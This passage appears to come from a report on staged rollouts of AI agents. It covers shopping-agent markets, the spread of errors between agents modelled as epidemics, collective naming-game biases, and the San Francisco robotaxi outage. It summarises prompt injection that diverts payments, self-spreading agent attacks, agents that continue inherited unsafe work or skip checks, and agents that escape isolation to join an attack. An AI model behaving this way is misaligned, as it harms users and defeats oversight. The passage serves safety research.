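When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A trial with only a few businesses available would therefore overstate how well these agents serve customers.

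To test dishonest sellers, Bansal and colleagues added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, rumours of food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it but was vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A trial with only honest sellers would not have revealed these weaknesses. Newer models have since replaced all five models, so the exact rates are out of date.

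### Counterparties that run the same kind of system

A real counterparty can differ from a test partner by running the same kind of system as the agent, adapting to the agents it meets, or gaining from the agent's mistakes. A larger exposure share is most useful for finding failures between copies of the same system, because those copies then meet more often.

A staged rollout works as a test for failures between agents only if the deployer's own product is on both sides of the transaction. Suppose a developer releases a shopping agent to a share p of customers, while a share r of sellers use agents made by other companies. If buyers and sellers are matched at random, a share p × r of purchases are between two agents. If r is 2 per cent, even full deployment puts agents on both sides of only 2 per cent of purchases. If sellers adopt agents two years later, a failure between buying and selling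 agents may become common long after the rollout has ended, when nobody is comparing stages.

### Counterparties that adapt

Counterparties need time as well as exposure to adapt. A larger p gives them more encounters to learn from, which may speed up their learning, but a stage must still last until they have learned for the result to appear. In the German petrol market, both stations would have had to stay on the software for more than a year. Ten one-month trials in different towns would not have been a substitute, because the learning would have started over in each.

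Bansal and colleagues simulated static markets, in which businesses did not learn from earlier sales. In a real market, a restaurant might discover that shopping agents take the first offer. It could then reply instantly and charge more, and slower restaurants with better food would lose customers. Bansal and colleagues warn of a race for speed at the expense of quality. The agents are biased towards the first offer from the first day of a rollout, but most of the harm would come after sellers had responded to that bias.

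Platforms may also learn. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. Consumers were worse off, even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement with each other.

### Counterparties that gain from mistakes

A counterparty that profits from an agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them, and that reason grows with p. Suppose a seller has N customers a year, and a share p of them use the same shopping agent. A trick that earns the seller an extra g from each of those customers brings in p × N × g a year. If the trick costs F to develop, it pays for itself within a year only when

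p > F / (N × g).

The table uses invented numbers: 200,000 customers, $2 from each one who uses the agent, and a development cost of $50,000. The threshold is then 12.5 per cent.

| Exposure share | Income from the trick in a year | Income minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | −$46,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $350,000 |

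Stages at 1, 5 and 10 per cent would show no exploitation, even if the developer observed millions of honest purchases. The rule of three cannot rule out later exploitation, because the failure rate is zero until the seller decides that exploiting the customers is worth the effort.

A seller who already knows a trick may also wait until full deployment to use it. Suppose the developer would notice and fix the weakness within a month. Before the fix, the seller would earn about $1,700 by using the trick at 5 per cent exposure, or about $33,000 by using it at full deployment. If the seller waits, the developer records no failures during the rollout.

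A seller who waits risks another seller using the trick first and prompting the developer to fix it. The more sellers know about a weakness, the less any of them gains by waiting. Sellers also have less reason to wait when a trick is cheap. The prompt injections in Magentic Marketplace were a few sentences in a business description, so F was close to zero and even a handful of customers would have repaid it. A small stage with real sellers may therefore expose cheap and widely known tricks early, but it is much less likely to expose a trick that takes months to develop or that only one seller has found.

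## Contagion between agents: outbreaks that need a minimum density

Some unsafe behaviour can spread from one agent to another, whereas a trick that works on a shopping agent usually harms only that agent's customer. For example, an agent might skip a required check to finish a task sooner and note the shortcut in a shared project file. Other agents that read the file may take the same shortcut and record it in their own files. How far the shortcut spreads depends on how many susceptible agents each affected agent meets, and therefore on the exposure share.

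### The reproduction number

Call the first agent to show the behaviour the seed. Suppose an affected agent deals with c other parties before it recovers, either because it drops the behaviour or because someone corrects it. A share p of those parties run the susceptible system, and each contact with one of them passes the behaviour on with probability q. On average, an affected agent then affects

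R = c × p × q

further agents. R is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics.

The seed affects R agents on average, each of those affects R more, and so on. Mathematicians call this a branching process, because each case branches into a random number of new ones. If R is below 1, the average number of cases, including the seed, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The same series describes a fall in prices that triggers further selling, but here R replaces the loop gain κ. When R is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can continue until few susceptible agents remain or someone stops it. R is proportional to the exposure share p, so the threshold is p = 1/(c × q).

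*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) checked part of this formula with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. One copy spread a false claim about an invented question, and the researchers varied how many other copies it could reach. Over 36 tasks, a third of the copies that received the claim adopted it, regardless of how many received it. The first copy therefore affected an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five.

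An R above 1 in the first step did not lead to an outbreak. When the researchers let the exchange continue on 12 of the tasks, the claim reached a third of the other agents in the fully connected group, about as many as the first messages alone would have persuaded. Six agents are too few to show much about later steps.

### A worked outbreak

In a hypothetical case, each affected agent has 50 contacts before it recovers, and each contact with a susceptible agent passes the behaviour on with probability 0.2. If the exposure share is p, then R = 50 × 0.2 × p = 10p, which reaches the outbreak threshold of 1 when p is 10 per cent.

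| Exposure share | R | Result of one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 cases on average |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 cases on average |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 cases on average |
| 11% | 1.1 | 18% of susceptible agents, if the outbreak takes off |
| 20% | 2 | 80% of susceptible agents, if the outbreak takes off |
| 25% | 2.5 | 89% of susceptible agents, if the outbreak takes off |

The figures above the threshold come from a standard equation. Let z be the fraction of susceptible agents that the outbreak eventually affects. Together, these agents pass the behaviour to each susceptible agent Rz times on average. If this happens at random, an agent's chance of escaping every time is e^(−Rz), so

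z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

For R = 2, z is about 0.80. The equation assumes that recovered agents do not pick up the behaviour again. Under the same assumptions, z is also the chance that a single seed starts a large outbreak, so at 20 per cent exposure about one seed in five still dies out.

In a population of a million agents, a seed at 9 per cent exposure leads to 10 cases on average. At 20 per cent, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 160,000 agents. A rollout with stages at 1, 5, 25 and 100 per cent would go from two cases per seed at the 5 per cent stage to outbreaks that can reach 89 per cent of susceptible agents at the 25 per cent stage. As with the loop gain, polynomial extrapolation from the first two stages would not predict this jump.

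An outbreak just above the threshold also grows slowly. At 11 per cent exposure, an outbreak that starts from one infected agent takes about 48 rounds of transmission to reach 100 new cases per round, compared with about 7 rounds at 20 per cent. If a round takes a day, a week-long stage at 11 per cent could end before anyone noticed the outbreak.

The threshold is less sharp in small populations. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an error as an outbreak if it reached at least seven agents. Outbreaks occurred in 5 per cent of runs when R was 0.64 and in 20 per cent when R was 1.2.

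### Why counting incidents misses the threshold

Suppose that, in the same population of a million, one agent in 10,000 becomes a seed each month. The developer can expect one seed and 1.1 cases at 1 per cent exposure, and five seeds and 10 cases at 5 per cent. Ten cases among 50,000 agents look like an ordinary rare fault that affects 2 agents in 10,000.

The rate per agent has almost doubled since the first stage, but the developer could hardly detect the increase. The first stage produced only about one case, and the monthly count at the 5 per cent stage typically varies by about six cases either way by chance alone. The rule of three does not help either, because it assumes that failures are independent, and these failures cause one another.

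Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that people catch from animals. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, explain that the total number of cases does not show how well such a disease spreads between people. Many infections from animals, followed by little human spread, can produce the same total as a few followed by a lot of human spread.

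### Tracing who affected whom

A developer that knows which agent affected which can estimate R while it is still below 1. Every case except a seed comes from another case, so

R ≈ (cases − seeds) / cases.

If five seeds lead to 10 cases, counting the seeds, R is 0.5. If R was measured at 5 per cent exposure and is proportional to exposure, it will reach 1 at 10 per cent, so the developer has located the threshold without crossing it.

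This method works for real diseases. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* grouped 135 cases in the Chinese city of Tianjin into 43 chains and estimated R at 0.67. The simple formula, with one seed per chain, gives 0.68. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated R at 0.30 for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Chain sizes alone gave them the same estimate and interval as full contact tracing. A developer may therefore need to know only which cases belong to the same chain, not the order in which they occurred.

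The estimate requires many chains. In the invented case, 100 chains at 1 per cent exposure would put R between about 0.04 and 0.16, and so the threshold between 6 and 25 per cent. At 5 per cent exposure, 100 chains would narrow the threshold to between 8 and 13 per cent. But at five seeds a month, collecting 100 chains would take 20 months. The developer could collect them faster by planting harmless test seeds, provided they spread in the same way as the real behaviour.

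Missing transmission records make the forecast too optimistic. If the developer's logs record only half of the transmissions, the agents affected through the other half look like new seeds. The estimate of R at 5 per cent exposure then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the forecast threshold rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

The forecast also assumes that c and q stay the same as the rollout widens. Staff often watch early stages closely and correct faults quickly, which gives an affected agent less time to affect others. If they take twice as long to correct faults after full deployment, c doubles and the threshold halves. And p must count every susceptible party an agent meets, including other companies' agents that run the same model, so R can keep rising after a developer finishes its own rollout.

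### Highly connected agents and shared channels

The formula R = c × p × q treats all agents as equally connected. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how errors spread in groups of language models, uses a more general condition. Errors become more common at first if the rate at which agents adopt them, multiplied by the network's spectral radius, exceeds the rate at which agents recover. The spectral radius is the number of contacts per agent when every agent has the same number, and it is larger than the average when some agents have many more contacts than others.

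Suppose the average in the invented case is still 50 contacts, but 99 agents in 100 have 40 and the hundredth has 1,040. On average, about 21 per cent of an agent's contacts are with one of these hubs, so the behaviour soon reaches one, and a hub can pass it to 26 times as many agents as an ordinary agent can. The average number of contacts of an agent that has just picked up the behaviour is

0.792 × 40 + 0.208 × 1,040 ≈ 248.

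R is now about 50p, and the threshold falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A developer that released the system to small customers first and to the hubs last would miss this drop, because it would trace chains only among ordinary agents and forecast a threshold of about 16 per cent.

In some networks the threshold disappears. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which most nodes have few links and a small number have very many, as on the internet. If such a network is large enough, an infection can persist at any rate of spread above zero, but at low rates it affects very few nodes. The nodes in their model have six links on average. If the infection passes along each link at a twentieth of the recovery rate, their approximate formula gives about 0.25 per cent of nodes infected. The same infection would die out in a network where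 every node had six links. The result helped explain why the computer viruses of the late 1990s often survived for months while reaching only a tiny fraction of computers.

It is unclear whether networks of AI agents have this structure. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* notes that the threshold behaves normally if very highly connected nodes are rare enough. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, by the same two researchers, also finds an ordinary threshold in networks where the number of links per node is effectively limited. Capping how many others an agent can reach could therefore make a staged rollout safer and easier to interpret.

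Niu and colleagues prove that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding recipients leaves the threshold unchanged. But in a broadcast channel, the sender writes once and every reader gets the whole message. If ten agents read a channel, R exceeds 1 when more than one reader in ten adopts what an affected agent posts and then posts it too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate from published test results that a channel with ten readers is enough for an outbreak even with the most resistant frontier model in those tests, though they did not observe such an outbreak.

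Cutting contacts also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. In an example by Niu and colleagues, an agent that is right 65 per cent of the time on its own needs a majority vote with 16 contacts to be right 90 per cent of the time. If agents adopt a third of the errors they receive, R at 16 contacts is 0.64, which is below 1, so a network can be both this accurate and safe. If they adopt two thirds, R rises above 1, to 1.28, and no network in the model is both. The example assumes that agents err independently, but copies of one model often do not.

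### How readily agents continue unsafe work

A canary mostly measures how often seeds arise. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate may reveal little about q. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical communication and finance. Each agent faced every scenario three times: as a normal task, as a direct request to do something harmful, and as unsafe work already under way that it was told to continue. A protected log recorded whether the agent itself carried out the prohibited action.

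| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models did no harm on normal tasks but continued the inherited work in 40, 55 and 95 per cent of scenarios. A canary on normal tasks would have shown no difference between these three. Refusal of direct requests was not a reliable guide either, since glm-5.3 refused or failed to carry out 80 per cent of direct requests and still continued more than half of the inherited work.

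With one run per scenario, the figures are rough. Zero failures in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Wu and colleagues also generated the inherited work with a model whose safeguards had been weakened, and real agents might hand over less persuasive material.

Most importantly, the study covers a single handover and does not show a self-sustaining outbreak. An agent that continues unsafe work does not necessarily pass it on. If it always did, R would exceed 1 with only two or three handovers per affected agent. Wu and colleagues say that estimating the real risk would require seed rates, actual contacts, onward adoption and recovery times from the same deployment. A staged rollout is a good time to collect these data, if the developer logs what each agent reads and does next.

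Agents can also have more contacts than the developer intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and found some in which supposedly separate runs could exchange data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a shared channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. A developer should therefore measure c rather than infer it from the system's design.

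### Measured spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates R directly for language-model agents. In its simulations, each person has a personal assistant, and the assistants interact only by reading and writing documents that their users exchange. The researchers placed harmful instructions in three documents and recorded which assistants picked them up and passed them on. They ran each of four models in three simulated communities of 30 assistants, for a total of 12 runs.

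Each assistant affected in the first 15 time steps affected 1.66 others on average (R = 1.66). R later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants became scarce. The last column of the table shows 1 divided by the early R, which is the exposure share p at which R would reach 1, assuming that R is proportional to p and that all other assistants are immune.

| Model | Early R | Assistants reached | Implied threshold |
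|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 60–80% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 90–100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 90–100% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 77–97% | 47% |

Every assistant in a run used the same model, so these results apply to full deployment. By this rough calculation, a rollout stage at 25 per cent would have been below the threshold for all four models, and most chains would have died out after a few cases. The estimates of R are based on only 19 to 30 early cases per model. One assistant that affected 19 others accounts for much of the Kimi estimate, which would be about 1.4 without it. The researchers also optimised the attack against each model, so an accidental fault would probably spread less.

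Spread was very uneven. About 53 per cent of affected assistants affected nobody, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. As *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* explains, this unevenness changes the probability of an epidemic even when R is the same. If spread in the invented case were as uneven as in these runs, a seed at 20 per cent exposure would take off about 45 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. A stage with one seed would then look safe more often than not, even though the rollout had already passed the threshold.

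Uneven spread also makes R harder to estimate. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated outbreaks and analysed them assuming too little variation between cases. They wrongly detected a change in R 10 to 16 per cent of the time, when the intended error rate was 5 per cent. A developer who makes the same assumption when comparing R between two stages could also detect a change that didn't happen.

Shared documents also make a rollout harder to reverse. In one run, a single document affected new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 cases. Another chain stalled for 23 steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. Returning every agent to the old version would not remove such documents, and agents that read them after the next release could restart the outbreak.

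### A projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) projects what a self-spreading attack could do in a population of 40,000 agents, about the number of active copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The projection uses the attack's success rates in laboratory tests, which ranged from 40 to 84 per cent depending on the model. In the projection, each agent has five contacts per cycle, so an affected agent initially affects between 2.0 and 4.2 others per cycle.

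Unlike in the worked outbreak, agents in this model can pick up the attack again after operators clean them, so the outbreak settles at a steady level. If operators clean 5 per cent of affected agents per cycle, it settles with 95 to 97 per cent of all agents affected. If they clean half, it settles at 37 to 58 per cent. But if they clean half and there is only one contact per cycle, the outbreak dies out.

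The speed of recovery affects the threshold even more. If only a share p of the agents were susceptible, the projection's formula would put the threshold for p at about 1 to 3 per cent with slow cleaning and about 24 to 50 per cent with fast cleaning. The same agents could start an outbreak at a 5 per cent stage if cleaning were slow, but not if it were fast.

These figures are projections, and nobody has observed an outbreak like this. The model assumes all agents are equally connected and that the attack works as well in public as in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because other messages would distract agents, people might notice and intervene, and some operators use stricter settings.

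### Evidence that agents resist contagion

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to develop ideas that agents would adopt and pass on, and tested them in small teams and in long chains of brief meetings. Some ideas spread from agent to agent at a roughly constant rate. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted completely in the chains. A short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely prevented it from adopting the ideas, even when the researchers searched for ideas that could overcome the warning. Agents with the warning sometimes persuaded agents that had adopted an idea to give it up.

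A warning this effective could prevent the rollout from ever reaching the outbreak threshold. In the invented case, R stays below 1 even at full deployment if q is below 0.02.

The same search failed to produce an idea that kept spreading on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but none was very successful. They describe the risk as real but currently limited. These results are better evidence about present conditions than the projection for 40,000 agents, which leaves out distractions and distrust.

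Attempts that die out are weaker evidence about denser networks, because they are expected at any R below 1. If R is 0.1, agents could have nine times as many susceptible contacts without an outbreak, but if R is 0.9, an increase of an eighth would be enough to start one. Susceptibility also depends on what agents are doing. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that idle agents without a defined role picked up ideas more easily than agents with tasks, partly because busy agents forgot to pass the ideas on. A rollout that tests only busy agents could therefore underestimate R for agents that spend much of their time idle.

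## Conventions in groups of language models: bias that no single agent shows

An outbreak starts with an agent that already shows the unsafe behaviour, but a group of agents can also settle on a behaviour that none of them favoured at the start. Suppose agents from many firms have to agree on a default supplier. Each agent may show no preference between two suppliers when a tester asks it alone, yet the group may choose the same one every time. This harms the other supplier, even though the agents lose nothing.

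### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. In each interaction, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't.

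The names are single letters, which each agent sees in random order. The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points, and they list its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points scored. They don't mention a group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek wider agreement.

Most groups had 24 agents, all running the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. With ten letters to choose from, partners rarely matched at first, but then the group quickly settled on one letter. Groups running any model except Llama 2 had a shared convention by population round 15. A population round contains as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had taken part in about 30 by then. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

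### Collective bias and committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues used a game with only two letters, Q and M, to test whether groups had a bias that individual agents lacked. They counted how often agents with no memory chose M, and how many of 40 groups settled on M. They also tested how many committed agents, which always choose the other letter, were needed to overturn a convention that all the other agents already followed.

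| Model | Isolated agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the figures for isolated agents differs significantly from 50 per cent, and Llama 3 slightly favoured the letter that never won. The evidence for Claude is weak, because fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the results for the Llama models.

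The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in an experiment with people. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

Tests of single agents can reveal some collective biases. When Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A in isolation, and the groups settled on A too. The bias towards M is harder to find because it depends on what is in an agent's memory.

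### How a slight lean takes over

In its second interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always keeps its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. This rule favours neither letter, because when an agent with M meets one with Q, they swap letters and the number of each in the group stays the same.

The bias towards M appears in the third interaction. An agent that played Q and then M, and failed to match each time, chooses M 55 per cent of the time. An agent that played M and then Q, and also failed twice, chooses M 85 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, this second agent would choose Q 55 per cent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the probability of choosing M is now 56 per cent.

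A simplified model shows how matching reinforces such a lean. Let m be the share of agents that currently use M, and suppose that every agent meets one random partner per round. Both partners use M with probability m², and they differ with probability 2m(1 − m). Agents that match keep their letter, and agents that don't match choose M next with probability r. The share in the next round is then, on average,

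m′ = m² + 2m(1 − m)r.

If r is 0.5, then m′ = m, and only chance moves the group towards either letter. If r is 0.6, a group of 24 that starts evenly split has about 13 agents using M after one round, 18 after five and 21 after ten. As M spreads, its users match more often and keep it, while users of Q match less often, until Q disappears.

### The effect of group size

In a small group, chance can still outweigh a lean. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how large a group must be before the lean always determines the outcome. Their agents chose between two socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could run with live models.

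In small groups, the word that happened to get ahead early often won. In large groups, the random fluctuations averaged out and the same word won whenever the group agreed. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

For example, when GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes and in every run at the largest. A tester who ran ten of the smallest groups would typically see a split of about six to four, which looks like chance. Group size can also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

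The direction of a group's bias also depends on the model. Groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", though isolated agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. A developer who replaced one model with another could therefore reverse a group's choice without any warning from tests of single agents.

There is some evidence of a size effect outside the naming game. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's opinion depends on those of the rest of its group, using three models, including GPT-5 mini. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink.

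### The effect of network shape

In these naming games, any agent could meet any other, but real agents often deal repeatedly with the same few partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks with 1,000 to 100,000 members. QwQ-32B groups took up to 12 times as long to agree when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, but the delay almost vanished with 256 neighbours. GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups also agreed more slowly on sparse networks, while Llama 3.1 groups showed no consistent pattern.

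The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". In groups of 10,000, "she" won every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four neighbours. The reversal became more certain as the groups grew, so it wasn't due to chance in small groups.

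Position mattered much more for committed agents. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections. Even with random placement, most models' conventions were easier to overturn on a network than in a fully mixed group, where every agent meets every other, so tests on fully mixed groups can overstate how stable a convention is. Passaro and colleagues note that live language models have played the naming game on networks only in groups of 16, in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), so the results for larger networks come from simulation.

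A convention can also be less stable than a direct test suggests. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that when agents have several conventions to choose from, a committed minority too small to move a group directly from one convention to another may still succeed by moving it to a third convention first.

### A few agents among people

In the early stages of a rollout, agents deal mostly with people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as agents become more common. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape in random pairs, and earned more when their descriptions were similar. The agents ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can interpret images.

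| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

Agreement rose between the first two rows but fell well below its starting level at 33 per cent, where a developer extrapolating from those rows would have predicted a further rise. At 75 per cent, the score recovered, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing things. The group with 12.5 per cent agents mostly compared the shape to something real, such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 75 per cent listed triangles and squares. A rollout that tracked only similarity would have missed this change, and also that people in the 75 per cent group agreed less with the final description.

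Judging by the number of participants, Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share, so some of the differences may come from the particular people involved. The group with the fewest agents had just three. The model matters too, because agreement was 0.73 with a smaller model at a share of 33 per cent.

It is also unclear whether a few agents reliably adapt to people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not, even when the researchers prompted the model to write more like a person. If the same happened in a rollout, a stage with few agents would show agents and people failing to develop a shared shorthand, but little about the conventions agents form with one another.

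When a developer updates some of the agents in a group that already interacts, the updated agents act as a committed minority if the new version sticks rigidly to its own habit. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold of 21 per cent, stages at 1 and 5 per cent would leave the old convention in place, and a stage at 25 per cent would overturn it. The agents running the old version would then switch too, so a comparison between the two versions would find no difference. A new version that adapts to its partners would be less disruptive.

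### Too few agents or too little time

A rollout stage may show no failures because too few agents interact or because it ended too soon. These problems call for different remedies. Running five Llama 3.1 agents for another year would not reveal a reversal that requires six interacting agents, and neither would running 10,000 agents that rarely interact.

Other failures appear only after more rounds. Llama 3.1's lean towards M was absent from an agent's first two interactions, so a test that stopped there would have missed it, however many agents were included. The tipping thresholds also depend on time. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave committed agents 30 population rounds to overturn a convention, and a smaller minority might succeed with more.

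Exposure and time also interact. Suppose a group needs about 30 interactions per agent to settle, as in the naming game, and each agent has ten interactions a day, a share p of them with other agents. Settling then takes

30 / (10p) = 3/p days.

The formula gives 3 days to reach agreement at full deployment, 12 days at 25 per cent exposure and 300 days at 1 per cent. If a sparse network slowed agreement twelvefold, full deployment would take 36 days, and a week-long stage would end before the convention formed at any p. The formula underestimates the time for small stages, because interactions with people would also fill the agents' memories and pull them towards human habits.

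### Toy games and remembered experiments

Critics doubt that these groups create conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game to 14 models and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. The models may be reproducing published experiments from their training data.

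In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models they questioned believed they were playing against one opponent, not a group. If every agent kept its first successful choice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Recognizing the game could explain much of the tendency to agree, but it explains collective bias poorly because it doesn't tell an agent whether to choose Q or M. Whether agents recognize the game matters less for a rollout than for social science, because a habit learned from training data can still cause harm. But agents may not show the same habit in work that doesn't resemble a known game.

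An independent test gives more reason for caution. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game with 12 small open models, and ten of them formed conventions. Initially, several models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the agents usually took longer to agree but still did so, on a name they already tended to favour.

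Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. One model formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described the agent's character, and in none when a table gave the same information, so developers can't assume a result from one prompt will hold for another. The models in this test were far weaker than current frontier models, and those in the original study are also out of date.

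The naming game gives agents no reason to prefer either option except that others use it. In real work, one supplier may be cheaper or one file format easier to read, and such differences could easily outweigh a bias of a few percentage points. Collective bias is most plausible where the options are about equally good for the task. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that even a simulation that explains a collective effect is incomplete until researchers compare it with data from deployed agents. None of the naming-game studies makes that comparison.

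## Robotaxi fleets: one shock and a shared support service

Robotaxis are AI agents that already work in public in large numbers, so they offer evidence from real deployment that the naming game lacks. On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of driverless cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, facing dark traffic lights. The cars all relied on the same remote staff and requested more help than the staff could give, which was enough to cause trouble without the cars copying or competing with one another.

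### Waymo's expansion as a staged rollout

Waymo has expanded one city at a time. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, after a long period with fewer riders there. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo now operates in 15 US cities and prepares each expansion with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Its driverless fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

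In the summer of 2024, the expansion exposed a minor problem with how the cars interacted. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, which helped prevent low-speed collisions. Its cars then began waiting between rides in a San Francisco car park. As they backed in and out of spaces they honked at one another, sometimes at four in the morning, and woke the neighbours. Waymo said the feature had worked well on the streets but it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks, and it changed the software.

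A Waymo seldom met another Waymo reversing on the street, but almost every car around it in the car park was a Waymo. The company therefore found the problem while its fleet was still fairly small, although some people lost sleep. A staged rollout can reveal a problem between agents early if the agents happen to gather somewhere.

### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Three days later Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo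 had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

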